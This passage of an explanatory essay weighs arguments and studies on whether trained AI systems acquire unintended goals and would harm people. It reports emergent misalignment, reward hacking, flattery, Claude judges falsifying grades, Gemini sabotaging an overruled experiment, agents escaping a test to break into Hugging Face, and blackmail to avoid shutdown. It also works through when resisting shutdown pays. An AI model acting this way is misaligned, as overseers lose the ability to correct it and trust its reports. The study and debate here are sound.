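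Even if progress is gradual, there would still be a first AI that could overpower people, and they couldn't safely test it. The behaviour of the last AI they could safely test is a good guide to how this one would behave if the two are almost the same, but a poor guide if AI-led research has produced several years' worth of progress in the months between them. The gradualist reply therefore also depends on companies taking the time to study each system and being willing to stop if they find something wrong.

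### Would the same reasoning condemn our descendants?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would also count against our own descendants. He summarises it as the claim that we can't predict what a mind will want once it leaves the conditions that shaped it, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. But culture and natural selection, he argues, will change our descendants too. If we divide the people of the future into a small "us" and a big "them", and they will be more powerful than us and want things we can't predict, the same reasoning implies that they will kill us and that we should prevent them from existing.

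Some people answer that AI would change much faster. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson asked the AI researcher Katja Grace whether speed was what worried her, or whether she expected a different kind of change. Hanson doesn't think speed matters in itself, since culture already changes people's values quickly, and he would rather measure time by how much the people or machines involved experience. But speed matters a good deal to anyone alive today. Slow changes in values mostly happen as one generation replaces another, while a fast change could put people at the mercy of strangers within their own lifetimes.

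Others answer that AIs can come to want almost anything, whereas humans inherit much the same drives in every century. Hanson thinks culture makes people nearly as easy to shape, and suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares underrate culture relative to DNA. Monks and suicide bombers, who act against inherited drives, support his view. Still, nearly all people feel pain and most love their children, even across very different cultures. A neural network would have to learn anything similar from its training.

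A commenter beneath *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* objects that Hanson has confused deliberate change with drift. The commenter argues that most ways of banging iron together don't make a working engine, but engineers can change an engine without breaking it because they choose their changes. Yudkowsky made a similar point years earlier in an essay on Read the Sequences, warning that people can't give up control of the future and still end up with anything they value. The objection has some merit, but nobody chose most of the changes in human values over the past thousand years, and few people now regret them all.

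Hanson is also less attached to present values than his opponents are. In a passage quoted in *Value Deathism*, he says it is "ok (if not ideal)" if our descendants' values differ from ours, as ours do from our ancestors'. In a 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion", he noted that people teach values to children but recoil from brainwashing them, and he worried about the worldwide control needed to stop every team from building an AI with unapproved values. He called such control "value totalitarianism", though he accepted that it was among the possible responses.

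His objection seriously weakens any argument that goes directly from "we can't predict what it will want" to "it will kill us". We can't predict what people will want in the year 2500 either, and hardly anyone concludes that they will be murderers. Yudkowsky and Soares need a further reason to think that an AI's unfamiliar goals would be deadly to people when our descendants' probably wouldn't be.

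## What do today's AI systems show about developers' control of goals?

Much of the argument about unintended goals concerns AI systems that nobody has built, but researchers can also test existing ones. They first did this in simple video games.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The coin game comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers use "goal misgeneralisation" to describe a system that keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In another of their games, a mouse that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept running to that corner after they moved the cheese. In a third, the agent earned points only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were two chests for every key, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the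 researchers supplied two keys for every chest, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though this gained it nothing.

Sometimes it isn't clear which goal is wrong. Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, though nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

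These agents were very simple. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels, against 55.5 percent for a baseline agent, and the small difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked inside such an agent and found signs that it didn't represent the coin at all, in which case it could hardly have pursued it. More varied training helps, even if it doesn't cover every case. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

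A language model is different because it contains fairly accurate information about what its developers want. Experiments on language models therefore provide more evidence about whether that information guides what the models do.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Betley's team called this "emergent misalignment". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear when the examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational.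 The effect therefore depended on both the flawed code and what it implied about whoever was supplying it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the result by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Fine-tuning on correct advice had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, even though a reward carries far less information than a written example.

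Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks it into about two million features. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the misaligned models. Some reasoning models wrote about playing a "bad boy" while working out their answers.

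Later work on other models supports this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a similar pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while adding it to an untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger in misaligned models, while those linked to empathetic language and help in a crisis became weaker. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites one proposed explanation for why a model would change its whole manner instead of just learning to give bad car advice, which is that the broad change is easier to learn through gradient descent.

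These models are misaligned in only some of their answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice with 168 unrelated prompts, eight times each, and between 27 and 35 percent of the answers were misaligned. The researchers had also chosen the bad training material deliberately. When Wang and colleagues used human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. And 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused, so this kind of fault seems easy to repair once a developer has noticed it.

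### Models that learned to cheat

Developers reward models for passing automatic checks, and a model can sometimes pass a check without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Ordinary training on human ratings fixed its behaviour in conversation but not in programming.

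Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still cheated, but mostly didn't become misaligned in other ways. Strict warnings against cheating made things worse. Presumably a model that cheats despite a warning learns to be the sort of character who defies warnings. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses this method, called "inoculation prompting", to train Claude.

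Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results independently. They trained Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so only cheating could pass them. Models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned, as measured by simulated conversations and by scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail somebody or frame a colleague. Models that had permission to cheat scored much like models that never cheated. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested, so the remedy may not always work.

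In their main experiment, they tested whether a model could acquire the permission in advance, as a belief, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models trained without the documents, the opposite of what one would have predicted from its stated beliefs. Its combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

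### Flattery

Flattery is the unintended tendency that most users have encountered. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants in the study rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the flattering model again, which helps explain how training on users' approval could produce flattery.

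OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check.

A model can flatter a user without misjudging the user's work. In an older example from Anthropic, a model gives a user's poem a high rating after reasoning privately that the poem is bad.

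Yudkowsky and Soares regard AI models' flattery of users as evidence for their view. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they compare it to a squirrel's urge to bury nuts. They argue that an AI that really aimed to improve users' lives would stop praising somebody who was sliding into psychosis, but some recent models continued. They suspect that the models' habit of inventing facts has a similar origin. They have a point about the flattery, since OpenAI didn't want it. But OpenAI chose the reward that encouraged it, and could trace the problem to that choice and reverse it, which nobody could have done for the squirrel's urge.

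### Do models have preferences of their own?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models prefer when nobody has given them a task. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then looked for a set of scores that would account for the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome $x$ has an average value $\mu_x$ and some random variation $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

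$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If one outcome has an average value of 1, another has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84 percent of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. They were also less likely to contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A. A model that answered at random would do this for a quarter of all triples of options, but the largest models did it less than 1 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also report some alarming rankings, including cases in which models valued themselves above people.

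Strikingly consistent answers don't show that a model has a goal. A person might rank 500 films consistently and never go out of their way to see any of them. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", with no option for indifference. The experiment does give some evidence that developers can control a model's preferences. The researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in scenarios it wasn't trained on. Researchers have to give a model a task to learn whether its preferences guide its behaviour.

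### False grades in a good cause

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) did this in the grading test that partly changed the Changing Lanes reviewer's mind.

The researchers collected 18 transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction, either to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems or to help run a system for watching citizens. A judge model then had to label whether the model in each transcript had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the test, the researchers told the judge that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train future models not to refuse such instructions. In the other, transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used for that training, so a false label would contribute to it.

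Opus 4.8 gave the false label in 74.4 percent of the first kind of case and 3.3 percent of the second. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 85.6 and 16.7 percent. In its reasoning, one Claude judge called the request "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself". A stricter definition of compliance cut the Claude models' rate of false labels to between 7 and 23 percent, and several of them often declined to give a label, which was permissible. But when the researchers kept the looser definition and added an official option to decline, some judges still lied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 26.7 percent of cases.

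GPT-5.5 gave false labels in only 11.1 percent of the first kind of case and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1 percent. This doesn't show that they are more honest in general, because Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. In a different simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved worst. It played a research assistant whose managers had overruled its objection to an experiment that would weaken a model's ability to report on itself. It secretly undermined the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in 8 more. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, though many interfered openly.

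These results bear on whether AIs care about anything beyond the task at hand. The Claude judges based their actions on how future models would behave, which no single grading job required. But the researchers had told them about this consequence, so the test doesn't show that they would have looked for it on their own.

The motive is also familiar, since a person with strong views about surveillance might falsify a form for the same reason. Anthropic presumably wants Claude to dislike helping to watch dissidents. It also wants Claude not to influence the training of AI models without permission, but it seems to have had more success with the first aim than the second. This partial success is uncomfortable for a developer because the model gives false reports to the people who would need accurate ones to correct it.

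### Motives in the 2026 incidents

The group of OpenAI agents that got around their isolation in July 2026, during a test of their hacking skill, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. A reader of the Changing Lanes review called this a clear-cut case of AIs wanting something, namely to pass a test.

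If METR is right, nothing in the incident suggests that the agents were seeking power or survival. They seem to have been seeking a high score, which is what training rewards. This is much closer to the chatbot that learned to please its raters than to an AI with a goal nobody could have guessed. The agents were still harmful to Hugging Face. Pursuing an ordinary aim very persistently was enough to take them well beyond anything their developer had authorised.

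In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The episode shows that one of the best-funded developers couldn't get the behaviour it wanted on schedule, but found the problem through testing before the public had the model. It reveals very little about the model's motives.

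### Teaching a character

Developers can also point to successes. Anthropic has written a long document, Claude's constitution, describing the values and character it wants Claude to have. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* how the company used the document to deal with one notorious failure. In fictional scenarios from 2025, Claude 4 models and their competitors sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

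The team concluded that nothing in Claude's later training had encouraged blackmail. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of conversations, so when the model acted alone with access to email, it drew on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. One piece of evidence was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

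Training the model on thousands of examples in which an AI resists a similar temptation reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime). When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice produced the best results for the amount of data, lowering the rate to about 1 percent, although they looked nothing like the tests. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 percent.

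In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model to benefit from these methods, scored zero on the tests.

Advice about other people's dilemmas changed what the model did in its own, which is good evidence that developers can correct more than the particular misbehaviour they have seen. But the researchers don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they can't rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would do something catastrophic. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, and Opus 4.5 still did. Opus 4.8, the model that gave false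 grades in nearly three-quarters of cases, came later and had the same kind of training.

Anthropic has begun to automate this kind of repair. In August 2026 it reported that automated researchers, AI systems that run alignment experiments, had reduced all ten of the failures they targeted. The result is encouraging for faults that are already identified and measurable, but finding unknown faults is a separate task.

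In October 2025, the company formally rated the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. Such ratings depend partly on how capable a model is, so they may have to rise as models become more capable, even if their character stays the same.

### What models read about AI

If models learn how to behave partly from stories about AI, developers could change the stories. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the text about AI in the training data. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would bring some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown.

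| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up only about 1 percent of the text. The second row suggests that writing about dangerous AI, including much of the literature behind this argument, makes models somewhat more likely to behave as such writing predicts. The last row suggests that developers can outweigh that influence without removing it.

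The advantage persisted after later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

But choosing between two written options is an easy test, and these models were far too weak to act on their choices. Jose and Stastny cite a study by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of similar training often didn't last through further training or carry over to more realistic tests. Their own model defended reward hacking in conversation and then changed for the worse when it practised it, which is a reason not to rely on documents alone.

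### Are the errors coherent?

An AI that reliably pursues the wrong goal is more dangerous than one that fails at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. They gave several models the same questions and programming tasks at least 30 times each, and split the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

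Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

As models reasoned or acted for longer, a larger share of their error was random. Model size had a mixed effect. In one family of models, the larger ones failed more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

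Their measure of incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as random and systematic errors both fall. Suppose a weak model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a stronger one has an error of 0.08, of which 0.06 is variance. Incoherence rises from 25 to 75 percent, although the stronger model makes fewer errors of both kinds. A developer or an AI can also reduce random error by combining several attempts, where the situation allows more than one.

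The study is limited in a more basic way as evidence about goals, because its main tasks had known right answers and the researchers think the models' training rewarded roughly the right thing. They say that where training rewards the wrong thing, they would worry about systematic error coming to dominate as models improve. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with that case, and the false grades look like an example of it. Opus 4.8 didn't mislabel transcripts at random, since it nearly stopped when the consequences changed.

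### Strange drives or familiar faults?

Defenders of the argument can fairly say that developers did not choose these results. No one at OpenAI wanted a model trained on bad car advice to suggest robbing a bank, and no one predicted that forbidding a model to cheat would make it more hostile. Developers discovered both effects by examining the models. If a few thousand examples can change a model's whole character, its good behaviour may depend on details of training that nobody has thought to examine.

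Critics such as Collier reply that the faults are recognisable. The misaligned models in these experiments resemble villains, flatterers, cheats and people who bend the rules for a cause. This resemblance may come from pretraining, since the internal evidence suggests that the "toxic persona" derives from characters in the pretraining data. None of the models pursued anything as odd as the nonsense strings that one version of Mink prefers. Once developers understood where a fault came from, they could usually reduce it greatly.

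So far, the critics have the stronger case about the kind of goals involved. The defenders' point about control is stronger, because developers mostly succeeded after a failure had shown them what to fix, and later models failed in ways the earlier fixes didn't cover. The human-like quality of present models may also come from pretraining and fade as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. The Hugging Face agents' interest in a scorer might be an early sign of that, or it might be what any ambitious student would do.

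### Models that notice the test

Most of this evidence comes from staged situations, which models increasingly recognise. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues chose case studies in which the model hadn't said this, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail rose from zero to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed the internal signs of this awareness.

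This is a problem for the critics, because developers can't easily tell a model that has become honest from one that has become better at spotting tests. Kutasov and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by experimenting on models pretrained before the blackmail scenario was published, but they can't do that with newer models.

If a model suspects it is being tested, its bad behaviour is also harder to cite as proof of dangerous goals. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may resort to blackmail because characters in such stories usually do, as Claude 4 apparently did. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. That is far too few runs to show whether its suspicion made any difference.

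Misbehaviour can be harmful even when a model believes it is in a test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, but the company was not part of it.

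## Why would an AI with unintended goals harm people?

Suppose training gives a superintelligence the unintended goal of proving as many theorems as it can. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably expect it to kill everyone, even though its goal has nothing to do with people. Their main reason would be instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate aims.

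Omohundro made an exception for AIs explicitly built not to preserve themselves. Bostrom was also cautious, writing that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such aims because they raise an agent's chance of success in a wide range of situations. Besides survival and resources, he listed better technology, greater intelligence and keeping one's present goals, since an AI will stop working toward its present goals if somebody changes them.

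### Three routes to human deaths

An AI with these aims could kill people because they were in the way, just as orangutans are in the way when a company clears a forest. Waste heat alone might be enough to kill them. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If an AI's factories ran on nuclear fusion and used a thousand times as much energy as people do today, their waste heat would equal about a sixth of the absorbed sunlight. That would warm the planet by something like 10°C, before counting further effects such as melting ice.

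An AI could also kill people to use resources. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that set out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. In one of Russell's examples, an AI whose goal is to cure cancer as fast as possible uses people themselves as the resource, giving everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to test its drugs.

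Or people might interfere. They could switch the AI off, retrain it, or build a rival superintelligence with different goals.

The first two routes matter only once an AI controls far more industry than exists today. A much weaker AI could worry about people interfering, but that gives it less reason to kill them, because it would also be safe if they were alive but unable to interfere.

### When would resistance pay?

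A reason to avoid being switched off isn't always a reason to fight about it. Suppose an AI has a 60 percent chance of reaching its goal if people can switch it off and a 90 percent chance if they can't. If it tries to resist and fails, they shut it down and it achieves nothing. When resistance succeeds with probability $q$, an AI that resists reaches its goal with probability $0.9q$, so resisting pays only if

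$$0.9q > 0.6, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

An AI with a one in ten chance of winning would do far better to cooperate. The argument that an AI would harm people therefore depends on the argument that it would be powerful. It also depends on how well the AI could do under human control:

| Chance of reaching the goal under human control | Chance if people can't interfere | Resistance pays if it succeeds more than |
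|---|---|---|
| 89% | 90% | 99% of the time |
| 60% | 90% | 67% of the time |
| 5% | 90% | 6% of the time |

The top row might describe an AI whose goal people are glad to help with. In the bottom row, the AI has little to lose by resisting, because people would never knowingly allow its goal or are about to retrain it. An AI in the middle row with poor odds today might also cooperate until its odds improve and then resist.

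The calculation leaves out everything else the AI cares about. If the AI considered harming people as bad as losing a 30 percent chance of reaching its goal, it would gain nothing by harming them, even if doing so guaranteed success.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to reach a compatible conclusion. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants, which limits the claim's use for prediction. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

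### A theorem about keeping options open

Until fairly recently, the case for instrumental convergence rested on examples and common sense. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model, a Markov decision process, consists of a list of states, the moves available in each, and a reward for each state. They ask what an agent would do if it always made the best possible choices.

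They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well such an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state for ever can expect 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, and with $n$ states to choose from it can expect

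$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

A robot that has been shut down can never leave that single state, so its power is 0.5. A robot that stays on and can settle in any of nine rooms has a power of 0.9. Shutdown would be the best of these ten outcomes for only one in ten of these random reward functions.

The result holds even if the rewards aren't random. If a reward function makes shutdown the best place to be, swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of the rooms makes the agent prefer that room. With nine rooms there are nine such swaps, so reward functions that favour staying on greatly outnumber those that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general version, in which "most" refers to the different ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. They apply it to Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen and staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities.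 Under most reward functions, an agent would avoid the ghosts, even though few of those functions resemble the game's real score.

The choice that gives an agent more power isn't always the one more likely to be best. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is the best move only a third of the time. The same figures could arise on a railway where trains from a distant station go to three towns, while a nearby station has quicker trains to two of them. The distant station gives a traveller more options, but going there makes sense only if she likes the third town best.

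The theorems apply to agents that choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold more widely, but acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also conjecture, but haven't proved, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

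The model also differs from real training in that its agent maximises its reward function, whereas a trained AI may pursue something other than its training score. To apply the theorem to a real AI, we would need to know which goals training tends to produce, and training doesn't tend to produce goals that assign reward to states at random.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the usual case for instrumental convergence moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Many people who want more money or influence also don't want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe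 requires that AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this.

He accepts that AIs will probably be misaligned to some degree. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but would endanger nobody. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours if it were a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which he takes as evidence that language models understand the difference between pursuing a goal and pursuing it at any cost.

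That is weak evidence about behaviour, since Jose and Stastny's model also didn't act the way it talked. The bank example is better. Scruples can outweigh the usefulness of power, and current models show something like scruples. But scruples don't always make a model safer. Claude's dislike of helping to surveil citizens seems to be part of why it gave false grades.

Thorstad's main objection to Turner and colleagues is that they show at most that agents will avoid shutdown, which is different from trying to disempower humanity. If people are trying to switch an AI off, it has to stop them somehow to avoid shutdown, but it could do that without killing anyone, by copying itself to another computer.

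Thorstad also imagines Dreamland, a vast network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that designers give the AI instead of a single shutdown state. Once the AI enters Dreamland, it can never leave. Since Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, the theorem implies that most agents would go there. Either this is an easy way to make AIs safe, or a sophisticated AI would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and treat them as one. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, and it seems right. But if a million similar states can count as one, the result depends on how someone divided the world into states. Bertrand's paradox raises the same kind of problem for counting goals.

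Finally, an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what a reshuffled version of those values would have favoured. Thorstad allows that reshuffling might matter if small changes in training could easily have produced the reshuffled values. Whether they could depends on how training works, which the theorem doesn't cover.

In "Instrumental Divergence", another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, asks what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds some biases, including one toward choices that leave more options open later. But according to Thorstad, Gallow doubts that disempowering people would keep more options open, because the AI might then have fewer agents to interact with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends instrumental convergence but concedes to Gallow that, while convergence gives AIs an incentive, it doesn't yield a prediction of what they will do.

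The formal work does support the modest claim that we shouldn't expect an AI's goal to happen to favour being switched off or leaving people in charge. How far the AI would go to avoid these outcomes depends on its other goals and its chances of success, as in the switch-off example.

### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Minsky's machine had a single goal, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If Alpöge and Claude's proof stands, achieving that goal took far less than a planet's worth of computers. An AI with such a limited goal would have little to gain from conquering anyone.

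The calculation about resistance also applies here. Let $a$ be the value an AI expects if it cooperates and $b$ the value if resistance succeeds, and suppose again that failure is worth nothing. Resistance has the higher expected value if its probability of success, $q$, is greater than $a/b$. An AI that wants one proof and will probably get it by cooperating has almost nothing to gain from resisting, so $a/b$ is close to 1. An AI that wants as many theorems as possible might get a million times as many from the solar system as from a data centre. If it values every theorem equally, a chance of success slightly above one in a million would be enough to justify resistance.

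Defenders of the argument reply that a trained AI would probably have many goals, and that one unlimited goal among them is enough, because it would still give the AI a use for more resources once the others were satisfied. This is partly right, but the risk the AI would accept depends on how fast the value of that goal grows. Suppose an AI's limited goals are fully satisfied and contribute 9 points, and its unlimited goal contributes 1. If the unlimited goal's contribution grows in proportion to resources, a millionfold increase takes the total from 10 points to just over a million, and the AI should revolt even if its chance of success is only about one in 100,000. But if the contribution keeps growing without ever exceeding 2 points, the total can't rise above 11, and the AI needs at least a 91 percent chance. The AI would always prefer more resources in both cases, but it would accept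 a small chance of success only in the first. Thorstad calls goals "rapid swamping" if an AI values them so highly that achievable amounts of success outweigh the harm of disempowering people.

Limited goals therefore protect people well against an AI that would be taking a risk by resisting, but poorly against one that is sure to win, because it would resist for even a slight gain if it had no reason not to. Bostrom noted that even an AI that wanted exactly a million paper clips might go on using resources to check that it had counted correctly. A very powerful AI would hold back only if some other goal gave it a reason to leave people alone. How much a little leftover kindness would achieve is a separate dispute.

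### Do machines lack the urge to dominate?

Pinker thinks people who have such fears are projecting a human vice onto machines. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that people associate intelligence with a wish to dominate because natural selection, a competitive process, happened to produce both in our species. He saw no reason to expect both in a machine designed by engineers.

In a related objection, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (May 2026) that natural selection is proven to produce selfish, aggressive creatures, while instrumental convergence relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that English uses "goal" for two different things. In his view, an evolved creature has drives that persist in every situation, a sense of self and a deep impulse to survive,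 whereas a digital system has a narrow target that depends on its context, and a language model does nothing unless asked.

But an AI can have an instrumental reason to do something without having an urge to do it. Boudry himself quotes Russell's summary of this, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Stockfish defends its king without fear of losing, and a robot that understood off-switches could avoid one in the same way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't seem to have been trying to dominate anybody either.

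Boudry also argues that language models only appear to deceive. Deception helps a moth whose wings mimic something else to spread its genes, but a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This may be a good account of deception in biology, but a developer who receives false grades from a model is misinformed whether or not the model had anything to gain. Boudry agrees that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

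His distinction does matter, because a robot's reason to survive ends when it finishes its job, while an animal's drive to survive continues. A robot that wants only to deliver coffee has no reason to resist being unplugged once the coffee is on the table, or even before then if a newer robot will deliver it just as well. So without an evolved urge to survive, AIs with short tasks should be considerably safer than animals of similar ability. This is much less reassuring about an AI that has a long-term goal and expects its replacement to have a different one.

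Language models are also more connected to evolution than the objection suggests. They didn't evolve, but they learned from the writing of humans, who did, and that writing is full of people who want to dominate others. The "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o shows that a model can pick up human vices from text that describes them.

### Could competition make AIs selfish?

Dan Hendrycks argues that competition is a form of natural selection and will favour selfish AIs. His argument doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, because AIs that behave selfishly can become more common without any of them working out that power would be useful.

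In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin argued that selection requires only three things: variation, inheritance, and traits that affect how many copies get made. Hendrycks thinks AIs meet all three requirements. Companies make many different models, base new models on successful old ones, and run more copies of whatever works best.

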